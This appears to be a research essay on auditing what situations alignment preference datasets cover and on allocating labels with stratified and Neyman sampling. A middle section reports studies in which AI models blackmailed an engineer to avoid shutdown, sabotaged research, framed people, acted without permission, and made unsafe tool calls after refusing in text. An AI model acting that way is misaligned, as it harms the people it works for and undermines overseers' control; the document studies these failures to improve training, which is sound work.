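The categories describe the form of a task, not its stakes. Advice seeking could include both choosing a birthday present and making a decision about chemotherapy, and a dangerous medical question may count as information seeking because the user asks for a fact. So the table doesn't show whether the share of professional advice is higher or lower than the share of advice seeking.

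An appendix gives figures for language and safety. TuluDPO is about 12% non-English, mainly French and German, while the other datasets are 96–99% English. The model rated 95–98% of each dataset as safe. The remaining 2–5% is a poor estimate of how many prompts are high-stakes, because safety ratings identify harmful content, and a frightened person's message about chest pain would normally be rated safe.

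Djuhera and colleagues left language and safety out of their selection criteria because neither was significantly correlated with performance after training. But they measured performance with 14 benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. A dataset could improve an assistant's responses to people in crisis without raising any of those scores.

Their selection, UltraMix, shows how optimising for such benchmarks can reduce coverage. It has 190,000 pairs, about 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and scores higher on most of the benchmarks. The team mostly kept clearly written prompts whose chosen responses got high scores from a reward model. That model was trained on datasets including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so it may be least reliable on prompts those datasets lack. The team added back some information-seeking and reasoning prompts but made no similar effort for advice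 seeking, which fell to 2.5% of the dataset. That is about 4,750 pairs, a little over half as many as in TuluDPO. Filtering for clear writing could also remove messages from people too distressed to write clearly, although nobody has measured that effect here.

### Anthropic's HH-RLHF

Anthropic released the HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset in 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that it had been cited more than 1,000 times and used to train more than 200 models.

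Crowdworkers produced the prompts by chatting with a model. For the helpful portion, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice or assistance. For the harmless portion, about 42,000 conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses (red-teaming). Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined, hoping to get more varied prompts.

Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. They named the clusters racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant. The irrelevant cluster contains prompts that could hardly provoke anything harmful, such as a question about whether time only flows forward.

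Self-harm is not on the list, but *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, mentions it among the subjects in HH-RLHF. K-means puts every prompt into one of the ten clusters, so a few hundred messages about self-harm could end up under violence or drugs. To count them, an auditor would need to define self-harm as a category in advance.

The dataset also has no severity labels. One crowdworker asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes, and all of these conversations count equally in training. A developer who wants to give severe cases more weight would first have to identify them.

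#### The quality of the "harmless" responses

The audit also examined the responses that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. The team read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random sample of about 4,200. Only 11.8% of the chosen responses were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem helpfully. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question. The other 43.7% were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse.

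The margin of error on 11.8% is about one percentage point for a sample of this size, but the labels involve judgment. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 on a scale similar to Krippendorff's alpha. The category totals were close both times, so they are more reliable than any single label. A classifier trained on the hand labels was right on 81% of harmful responses and 79% of unhelpful ones, but only 52% of acceptable ones, the category that mattered most.

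A comparison between two bad responses still gives a reward model information about which is worse, but it gives no direct evidence that a good response should score higher than both. The problem is greater for developers who first train a model to imitate the chosen responses, since many of those are harmful or useless. The prompts may still be worth keeping, since a developer could generate new responses to them with a current model and collect new judgments.

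Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless portion, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful one. An audit that counted only topics would have missed this imbalance, which a retraining experiment linked to needless refusals.

#### The Value Imprint audit

Obi and colleagues labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand to see which values its conversations express. Information seeking accounted for 37.0% and wisdom or knowledge for 30.8%, followed by empathy and helpfulness (6.1%), well-being and peace (5.9%), and justice and rights (3.1%). Each item got only one label, so a question about how to leave a violent partner could count as information seeking.

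The team then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the full dataset. People checked 500 of its predictions, including some from two other datasets, and agreed with 84% of them. The 16% error rate is five times the share of the justice and rights category, so for small categories the hand-labelled percentages are more reliable than the classifier's totals.

Two details of the setup also limit the classifier's results. The team classified the chosen and rejected versions of HH-RLHF's 169,352 comparisons separately, which gave 338,704 texts. Both versions share a prompt, so the number of texts overstates the number of situations. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text, while the average prompt has about 155 by Chehbouni and colleagues' count. It probably missed the user's last message in many long conversations.

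### Moral and personal content in three datasets

Researchers at Meta compared HH-RLHF with two newer datasets while studying sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also examined Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' responses, and Community Alignment, which has judgments from annotators in five countries. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left about 12,800 from Chatbot Arena, 18,100 from HH-RLHF and 11,000 from Community Alignment. A language model labelled the subjects of the claims, and one example could have several:

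| Subject of the user's claims | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 86.4% | 91.7% | 59.4% |
| The user's actions or work | 63.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% |
| Moral or interpersonal matters | 18.1% | 12.6% | 30.2% |
| The user's view of themselves | 9.8% | 13.3% | 37.0% |
| The nature of AI | 8.9% | 6.2% | 2.8% |

Community Alignment has by far the most moral and personal content, which fits its purpose of studying differences in values. About 71% of its retained examples are in languages other than English, while almost all the retained examples from the other two datasets are in English.

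These percentages are shares of the examples that were kept, not of the whole datasets. If the team sampled the full 50,000 examples from HH-RLHF, the 12.6% with moral or interpersonal claims would be about 4.6% of the sample. The share of moral content could be higher, because a question such as "Should I report my brother to the police?" contains no clear claim and might not have been kept.

The choice of judge can also change such figures. When the team had three language models check the same 28,402 responses for inappropriate agreement, the models flagged 42.1%, 32.2% and 30.6% of them. The labels for the subjects of claims may be more consistent because they require less judgment, but the published shares come from a single model.

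Preference datasets that cover the same situation can still train models to behave differently. On false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters were 23.4 percentage points more likely to prefer the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. As the stakes of the claims rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. For high-stakes categories, auditors should read a sample of the judgments as well as count the prompts.

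### Dedicated safety datasets

Some datasets focus on safety and have finer labels than HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Pref-CTRL* (2026) notes that each response also has its own safety labels. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), a 10,000-example version covers more than ten kinds of harm, including insults, crime, emotional harm and breaches of privacy. The related BeaverTails dataset has more than 300,000 labelled question–answer pairs and 14 categories of harm. Its prompts come from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so it improves the labels more than it adds new situations.

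Categories of harm help a developer find prompts on which an assistant might say something toxic or help a criminal. They are less useful for finding prompts where a well-meaning user could get hurt. An answer that gives the wrong drug dose, for instance, involves no insult, crime or breach of privacy.

Safety data can also be a small part of a larger mixture. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists the sources of RLHFlow, a public mixture for training reward models. PKU-SafeRLHF contributes 26,874 of about 796,000 pairs, or 3.4%. The mixture includes only the helpful portion of HH-RLHF, so it lacks the red-teaming conversations. UltraFeedback supplies 340,025 pairs, or 43%, but these come from only about 60,000 prompts. Safety data may therefore make up more than 3.4% of the mixture's prompts.

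### Coverage by situation

The next table combines these findings for six situations. "Measured" means an audit gives a figure, "absent" means the dataset's design rules out the situation, and "unknown" means these audits did not count it. An asterisk marks figures that apply only to examples in which the user makes a claim.

| Dataset | Crisis | Professional advice | Long conversations | Agentic tasks | Non-English | Moral conflict |
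|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: 12% | Unknown |
| UltraFeedback, ORPO, HelpSteer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: 1–4% | Unknown |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Measured: 1–4% | Absent |
| HH-RLHF | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: 2.3 turns on average | Absent | Measured: almost none* | Measured: 12.6%* |
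| Chatbot Arena | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: almost none* | Measured: 18.1%* |
| Community Alignment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: 71%* | Measured: 30.2%* |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of the measured cells are only approximate. The figures for moral conflict include all moral and interpersonal claims, many of which involve no conflict. HH-RLHF conversations average 2.3 turns, so most are short, but some may be long.

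None of these audits counted prompts about crises, professional advice or agentic tasks, although mistakes there can do the most harm. The datasets are public, so anyone could fill in many of the unknown cells with a classifier and a few thousand hand labels.

Outsiders cannot audit the preference data behind the assistants most people use because, as Djuhera and colleagues note, most developers of frontier models do not disclose it. Outsiders can still test how such an assistant responds to someone in crisis, but the test does not show how many such prompts, if any, people judged during its training.

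## Judging which situations need prompts of their own

An audit can show that a dataset has no prompts about some situation, but the gap may be harmless. A situation needs its own prompts only if training on other prompts does not generalize to it and the resulting failures are frequent or harmful enough to justify the labeling work.

### Two views of what fills a gap

One view is that an assistant falls back on its pretraining. A language model first learns to continue text from the internet, including science fiction about AIs that turn on their makers. Feedback then changes its behaviour in the situations covered by the feedback, but the model may behave much as it did before in other situations. On this view, every important situation needs examples.

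The other view is that good feedback teaches something general, such as honesty, which the assistant then applies to unfamiliar prompts. This is supported by a project in which Anthropic had its models do alignment research on their own. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Its best solution used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on alignment benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released model. But Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure, and a small dataset is most likely to miss those failures.

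Both views can be right, because the same examples can teach different lessons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The cheese data was consistent with both values, so it could not determine which one a model would learn.

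### Claude 4 and its chat-based alignment data

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models acting as agents in fictional dilemmas sometimes did serious harm to protect themselves or their goals. Claude 4, for example, would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes it largely to a gap in what the alignment data covered. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data was chat without tool use, which had been enough for earlier models that people used mainly for chatting.

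Two of their findings support the idea that Claude fell back on pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the alignment training applied mainly to the Claude character. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not target the test scenarios.

The team also considered whether other training had taught the bad behaviour. They think this is unlikely, because alignment kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But that run used only tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it is weak evidence about whether training in coding and other skills could have taught the behaviour.

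Such training can make models less safe, at least smaller ones. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless web-browsing tasks, and the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 23.8% to 61.9%. Part of the increase reflects greater skill, since success on harmless tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, but refusals of harmful tasks also fell from about 32% to 8%. Further training does not always erase earlier safety training, however. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents given safety training first kept 84% of its safety gains after training for helpfulness.

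#### Filling the gap directly

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
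| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The team first had Claude generate scenarios similar to the test, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour by only 7 percentage points. Selecting transcripts with the reward model used for RLHF worked even less well. The team thinks this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations, which made its scores least reliable for the behaviour that most needed correction.

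The team next kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. They added instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act transparently, and removed these instructions before training. The new responses more often explained why the assistant would not misbehave, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

#### Advice to users

The most efficient dataset contained no scenarios in which the AI itself faced a dilemma. Instead, users asked for advice about situations in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Three million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The resulting model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour. (The post's introduction says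 the advice data reduced misbehaviour to zero, but its detailed results imply a rate of about 1%.)

The quality of the responses was again crucial. Claude had rewritten them to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the company's intentions for Claude's character and values. When the team skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A set of prompts could therefore pass a coverage audit and still do little to reduce misbehaviour. In a preference dataset, the similar risk is that both responses to a prompt are poor, as in much of HH-RLHF.

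The advice result is evidence that training can carry over from chat to agents, but the prompts were far from a random sample of chat. Anthropic designed them around the ethical problem in the test, a temptation to break rules to reach a goal. The test used a new format and had the AI face the dilemma itself, but the underlying problem was much the same.

#### Adding tools that nobody needs

In another experiment, the team started with chat prompts that mostly contained a harmful request and little or no system prompt. They left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and a more varied, complex system prompt. The tools were never useful for the request. When they mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, scores on the agentic tests improved faster than with the simple prompts alone.

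The post's introduction calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, while its results section calls it small but significant. The team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Even a small gain could be worthwhile, though, because a developer can automatically add tools and system prompts to existing user messages.

#### The limits of the evidence

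Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures, and that Claude might still take harmful actions in untested situations. Most of their experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and other companies' models may respond differently. The researchers cannot fully explain why some of the methods work. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

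Later work supports the first warning. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new scenarios in which several later Claude models intervened in their users' work without permission, although they usually admitted it. These were stress tests, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### From chat to tools in other models

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to the same request with and without tools. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program then checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health data.

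| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call | The same share with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

A high refusal rate in chat did not guarantee safe tool use. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often as Llama. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

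Some of the difference may come from wording, because the tool-use prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) also found single responses, from all six models it tested, in which the text refused a request while the tool call carried it out. There were 219 such cases even with safety instructions in the system prompt.

These two studies tested finished models, so they do not show how a particular set of training prompts affects tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on 80 harmful requests, each paired with a plain-text refusal, and 80 harmless examples. In three combinations of model and training method, the model made fewer harmful tool calls and still made the harmless ones. Other models did not learn the intended behavior, and two of them stopped using the tool for harmless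 requests as well. The paper calls this a pilot, and each result comes from a single training run.

Li and colleagues had more success with two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. They trained the models first on documents explaining a set of principles, then on single-turn conversations that followed those principles. In the test, each model managed a company's email and found a plan there to replace the model. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With far more conversations, however, the second model's rate fell close to zero without the documents.

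Documents alone seem to do much less. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose to behave well. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to those documents but showed no consistent benefit in more realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow, so its experiment did not test the combination that worked for Li and colleagues.

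### Other languages

Evidence is mixed on whether different languages need prompts of their own. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which English safety training improved refusals in other languages, but says that these studies relied heavily on literal translations and on languages with more training data. The paper's own study covers Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi.

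The team compared a model's internal activity on harmful and safe prompts. The average difference in English gives a direction associated with refusal, r_en. The corresponding difference in another language is r_l. The share of the English signal that survives is

retained share = (r_en · r_l) / (r_en · r_en)

where the dot denotes the dot product of two vectors. A value of 100% means that the full English signal is present, and a negative value means that the activity points the other way. The main results give 12 pairings of three models with the four languages. For literal translations, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of these, and negative in 6. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

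These figures concern activity inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the study did not measure how often the models refused. A weak refusal signal does not necessarily lead to a harmful answer. When Gupta and colleagues restored a similar signal in models using tools, it prevented only some of the unsafe calls, so other processes must also affect behaviour. The result is a reason to test Hausa or Twi separately, but developers should decide whether new prompts are needed based on the assistant's responses.

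The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes alternatives to translating the training data, which change the training objective so that safe behaviour in one language carries over to others. These methods can backfire. In one study, copying a stronger model's refusals without filtering out the ambiguous ones raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) by up to 16.6 percentage points.

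### Long conversations

Models that respond safely at first often become less safe later in the conversation. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test using Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 in the first turn to 6.5 in the second and 5.5 in the third. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that leading models that seemed robust on isolated prompts could fail quickly in structured conversations.

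Conversation length may not be the main cause. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) attributes the decline it measured to persistent pressure from the user, and does not claim to isolate the effect of turn count. *TRACE* (2026) cites earlier work in which trying many variations of a single-turn attack recovered much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks. So prompts that only add small talk before a request may not reproduce the problem.

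These studies are about users who push for harmful answers. An assistant could pass an adversarial test and still badly handle a conversation with a sincere user whose crisis becomes clear over forty messages.

### Unfamiliar agent tasks

Even within agentic work, safety may carry over to new tasks less well than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks. The first version imitated GPT-5.2 with safety instructions, and the second imitated it without them. On familiar tasks, the two had similar imitation errors, 16.5 and 15.8. On new kinds of task, the first version's error rose to 25.9, while the second's rose only to 16.9.

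Their explanation is that a small change in a task can require a large change in how to do it safely. For example, the steps for creating any two customer accounts are almost the same, but if one email address is invalid, a safe agent should stop and warn the user. They proved a version of this claim for a simple control problem, but the theorem does not guarantee that safety is always harder to generalise. The language model had only 1 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

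Training can still teach agents to respect rules in new tasks. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used tasks in which an agent could earn more reward by breaking a stated rule, for example by using more of an external service than the user had authorised. Shen trained one version of a model with a reward for its work alone, and another with an added penalty for any violation. Shen then tested both on 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence changed midway, which had not happened in training. The version trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of its attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the other.

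In another test, Shen trained both versions on software-repair tasks and tested them on a resource-allocation task. The version trained without the penalty broke the rules for gain in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 27.4% for the version trained with it. Both comparisons may overstate how much new protection the model learned, because the version without the penalty had been learning to break rules. The main experiments used a single model with 4 billion parameters. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) also found that a defence trained on one set of tools worked on eight others.

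### Holding out a category

With results this varied, a developer needs to test their own assistant and data. The most direct way is to leave a whole category out of training and see how the assistant handles it:

1. Set aside some prompts from the category for testing.
2. Train one copy of the model on the full dataset, including the category's other prompts.
3. Train a second copy from the same starting point without the category. Replace its prompts with others, so that both copies train on the same number of labels.
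4. Test both copies, and the starting model, on the prompts from step 1.

Let F_start be the starting model's failure rate on the category, F_out the rate after training without the category, and F_in the rate after training with it. Then

gap = F_out − F_in

share carried over = (F_start − F_out) / (F_start − F_in)

The gap is the improvement from the category's own prompts. The second figure is the part of the total improvement that comes from other prompts.

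Suppose the developer with the invented log runs this test on two categories, with 400 test prompts for each:

| Category held out | F_start | F_out | F_in | Gap | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | 20% | 6% | 5% | 1 point | 93% |
| Agent tasks with irreversible actions | 30% | 24% | 6% | 18 points | 25% |

Training on other prompts taught the assistant most of what it needed for professional advice but little of what it needed for agent tasks. The 95% margin of error for the agent gap is about 5 points, so agent tasks clearly need their own prompts. For professional advice, the margin is about 3 points, and the true gap could be zero or about 4 points.

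A small gap can matter in a common category. The log contains 294,000 requests for professional advice, so a gap of 1 percentage point means 2,940 extra failures. The 18-point gap on 1,000 agent tasks means 180 extra failures. Leaving out the agent prompts is therefore worse than leaving out the professional advice prompts only if the average agent failure does more than about 16 times as much harm as the average failure in professional advice.

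#### Getting a meaningful result

The starting model should not already have had alignment training on the category. If it has, the second copy may do well because of that earlier training, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the category needs no prompts. Similar prompts elsewhere in the dataset cause the same problem. A developer who holds out agent tasks should also look for related prompts, such as chats about deleting files, and decide whether those will still be in the real training data.

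The choice of held-out category also matters. Slutzky and colleagues held out whole types of task, which is a much harder test than changing the names and email addresses in familiar ones. A developer can't find out whether chat data is enough for agents by removing only one kind of agent task.

Test prompts should come from a different source than the training prompts where possible. Otherwise, the copy trained on the category may learn the habits of a particular writer or generator, which makes F_in too low and exaggerates the gap. Narrow tests can also be misleading. After training on scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

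Each category requires another training run, so developers may want to begin with cheaper experiments. Kutasov and colleagues made most of their comparisons by training on example answers, and they report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Smaller models are also cheaper to train, but a gap found in a small model may differ in size in the model the developer plans to release.

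For rare situations, the main obstacle is a shortage of prompts. If the first copy trains on 500 agent tasks and the test uses another 400, the developer needs 900 of the 1,000 agent tasks in the log.

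## Dividing prompts into groups and allocating the labels

A hold-out test can show that agent tasks need prompts of their own, but not whether those tasks should get 50 labels or 1,000. Survey statisticians have studied a similar problem since the 1920s, which is how to divide a fixed number of interviews among the strata of a population. Developers can divide labels among groups of prompts in the same way.

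### Building the strata

A developer can group prompts by topic, stakes, language, length or the presence of tools. Language, length and tools matter because a model that behaves safely in short English chats doesn't always do so in other settings. A classifier can easily recognise topics, like the task categories in the audits, but topic is a weak guide to harm. Stakes therefore need a separate judgment about the worst likely result of a bad response.

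Using all five variables at once creates too many strata. Ten topics, three levels of stakes, five languages, three lengths and two settings for tools make 900 combinations, or about 22 labels each from a total of 20,000. In an example with 100 labels in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 20 strata gave more accurate estimates than 40, 30 of which got only two labels each. The lecture notes *Stratified Sampling* (2025) require at least two labels per stratum, because a single label can't show how much a stratum varies.

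Each prompt must belong to only one stratum, but some prompts fit several. For example, someone who asks about a dose of paracetamol after a break-up may be both seeking medical advice and in crisis. A simple rule is to put each prompt in the highest-stakes stratum that fits.

Classification errors put some prompts in the wrong group. If a classifier for the invented log has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the group it flags as crises contains 4,000 real ones and about 10,000 false alarms, so 5,000 labels in that group would cover only about 1,400 real crises. The other 1,000 crises remain among millions of ordinary requests, where a sample of one prompt in 1,000 would include about one of them. The allocations below assume that the developer has already located the rare groups, which is itself a hard problem.

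### HelpSteer3-Preference

Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a public example of a stratified preference dataset. Of its 40,476 comparisons, 46.0% are general, 21.9% involve code, 19.9% are in languages other than English and 12.2% concern science, technology, engineering or maths (STEM).

The code and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered. The team sampled these roughly in proportion to how often each language appears in ShareGPT, so Python makes up 38.2% of the code prompts and Chinese 30.2% of the multilingual ones. The general and STEM prompts came from WildChat. A companion paper, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), explains that software sorted them into about 4,400 topics. The team sampled evenly across topics and oversampled prompts that a language model had rated 4 or 5 out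 of 5 for complexity.

Sampling evenly across topics gives a rare topic as many prompts as a common one. But the roughly 23,600 general and STEM comparisons come to only about five per topic, which is very few for a topic like overdoses.

The team also had to handle classification errors. The model used to identify the programming language a prompt required sometimes returned a framework such as Flask instead. The team told annotators to skip prompts with the wrong natural language. They considered STEM too broad to classify automatically, so their contractor sorted the STEM prompts by hand.

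Stakes were not part of the design, and complexity is a poor substitute. The model rated complexity by the number of instructions and constraints, so "I took thirty pills, what should I do?" would probably get a low score. The filters could also remove high-stakes prompts. The team excluded potentially unsafe content, and they dropped general and STEM prompts of fewer than 10 characters because most were greetings, but this could also remove a prompt like "Help me". These choices are reasonable for a dataset about general helpfulness, but a developer who copied the design would still have to collect high-stakes prompts separately.

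### Proportional and Neyman allocation

Let N_h be the number of prompts in stratum h, n_h the number of labels it gets, and S_h the standard deviation of the judgments within it. If each judgment is pass or fail and the failure rate is p_h, then S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

To estimate the number of failures in the whole log, the developer multiplies each stratum's sampled failure rate by N_h and adds the results. As long as each sample is a small part of its stratum, the variance of this estimate is about

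V = Σ N_h² · S_h² / n_h

Proportional allocation makes the sample size in each stratum, n_h, proportional to the stratum's size, N_h. *Stratification*, a textbook chapter on survey methods, shows that this gives estimates at least as precise as those from a simple random sample of the same size, and more precise if the strata have different averages.

It is usually possible to do slightly better. One more label in stratum h reduces V by about N_h² · S_h² / n_h². If that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there lowers V. At the best allocation there is nothing to gain from moving labels, so N_h · S_h / n_h must be the same in every stratum. With n labels in total, this gives

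n_h = n · N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k, with the sum running over all strata k

The result is called Neyman allocation. Neyman (1934) derived it and described its use in a survey of Polish workers. The Russian statistician Tchuprov had already published the same solution in 1923.

Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of ordinary requests, 5% of requests for professional advice, 10% of crises and 20% of agent tasks with irreversible actions:

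| Stratum | N_h | Failure rate | S_h | N_h · S_h | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 9,700,000 | 1% | 0.099 | 965,138 | 19,400 | 18,720 |
| Professional advice | 294,000 | 5% | 0.218 | 64,076 | 588 | 1,243 |
| Acute crises | 5,000 | 10% | 0.300 | 1,500 | 10 | 29 |
| Irreversible agent tasks | 1,000 | 20% | 0.400 | 400 | 2 | 8 |

Agent tasks get only 8 labels, even though that is four times as many as before. They account for 200 of the log's 112,400 failures, so even a large error in their failure rate hardly affects the total. An allocation that minimises the overall error will always give few labels to such groups, because a deleted database and a clumsy paragraph each count as one failure.

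The improvement in the overall estimate is also small, at about 4% less variance than under proportional allocation. *Stratification* cites Cochran's standard 1977 textbook for the finding that gains from Neyman allocation are generally small, and says proportional allocation is more common in practice.

#### Estimating the spread in each group

A developer doesn't know S_h, the standard deviation within group h, before collecting labels and has to guess it. Neyman warned that adjusting the allocation wrongly could give worse results than proportional sampling.

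Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preference data. Automatic judges scored every pair of responses, and the team grouped pairs with similar scores. In every case, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was higher without this grouping, by 7–62%. The team then used the judges' confidence to guess where human opinions would vary most, and gave those groups more labels. The effect on error ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

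In a further test on 19 question-answering systems, the effect ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scorer rated one group of answers as almost certain to have adequate evidence, so the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to 5. People found adequate evidence for only 77% of those answers. An assistant's crisis responses could cause the same problem if an automatic judge rates them highly but a clinician would not.

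A small pilot sample is a safer basis for allocating labels than a judge's confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) starts with 10 labels per stratum and adjusts the estimated failure rate so that no failures in 10 labels counts as 4.5% instead of zero. The stratum can then still receive more labels if the pilot missed its failures by chance.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.75 to each estimated S_h to protect against bad estimates. For pass-or-fail judgments, S_h can't exceed 0.5, so the constant is always the larger term. Apart from rounding and limits on group size, no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's. The allocation therefore stays close to proportional, but the method still reduced mean squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling.

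#### Labels with different costs

If a label in stratum h costs c_h, the developer should compare the reduction in variance per dollar, N_h² · S_h² / (c_h · n_h²). Making this equal across strata gives

n_h proportional to N_h · S_h / √c_h

Suppose a label costs $1 for an ordinary request, $4 for professional advice or a crisis, and $25 for an agent task, which a specialist has to check step by step. With a budget of $20,000, the formula gives 17,575 labels to ordinary requests, 583 to advice, 14 to crises and one or two to agent tasks. High-stakes prompts often need expensive experts, so adjusting for cost tends to shrink their already small share of the labels.

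### Minimum quotas

The simplest remedy is to guarantee every stratum a minimum number of labels. *Stratification* recommends dividing part of the budget equally among the strata and allocating the rest in proportion to their size or by Neyman's formula. If the developer reserves 500 labels for each of the four strata and allocates the other 18,000 proportionally, the strata get 17,960, 1,029, 509 and 502 labels.

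This allocation raises the standard error of the overall failure rate by only about 0.5% compared with proportional allocation, and the failure rates for crises and agent tasks each have a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. With the 29 labels that Neyman allocation would give crises, their margin would be about 11 points.

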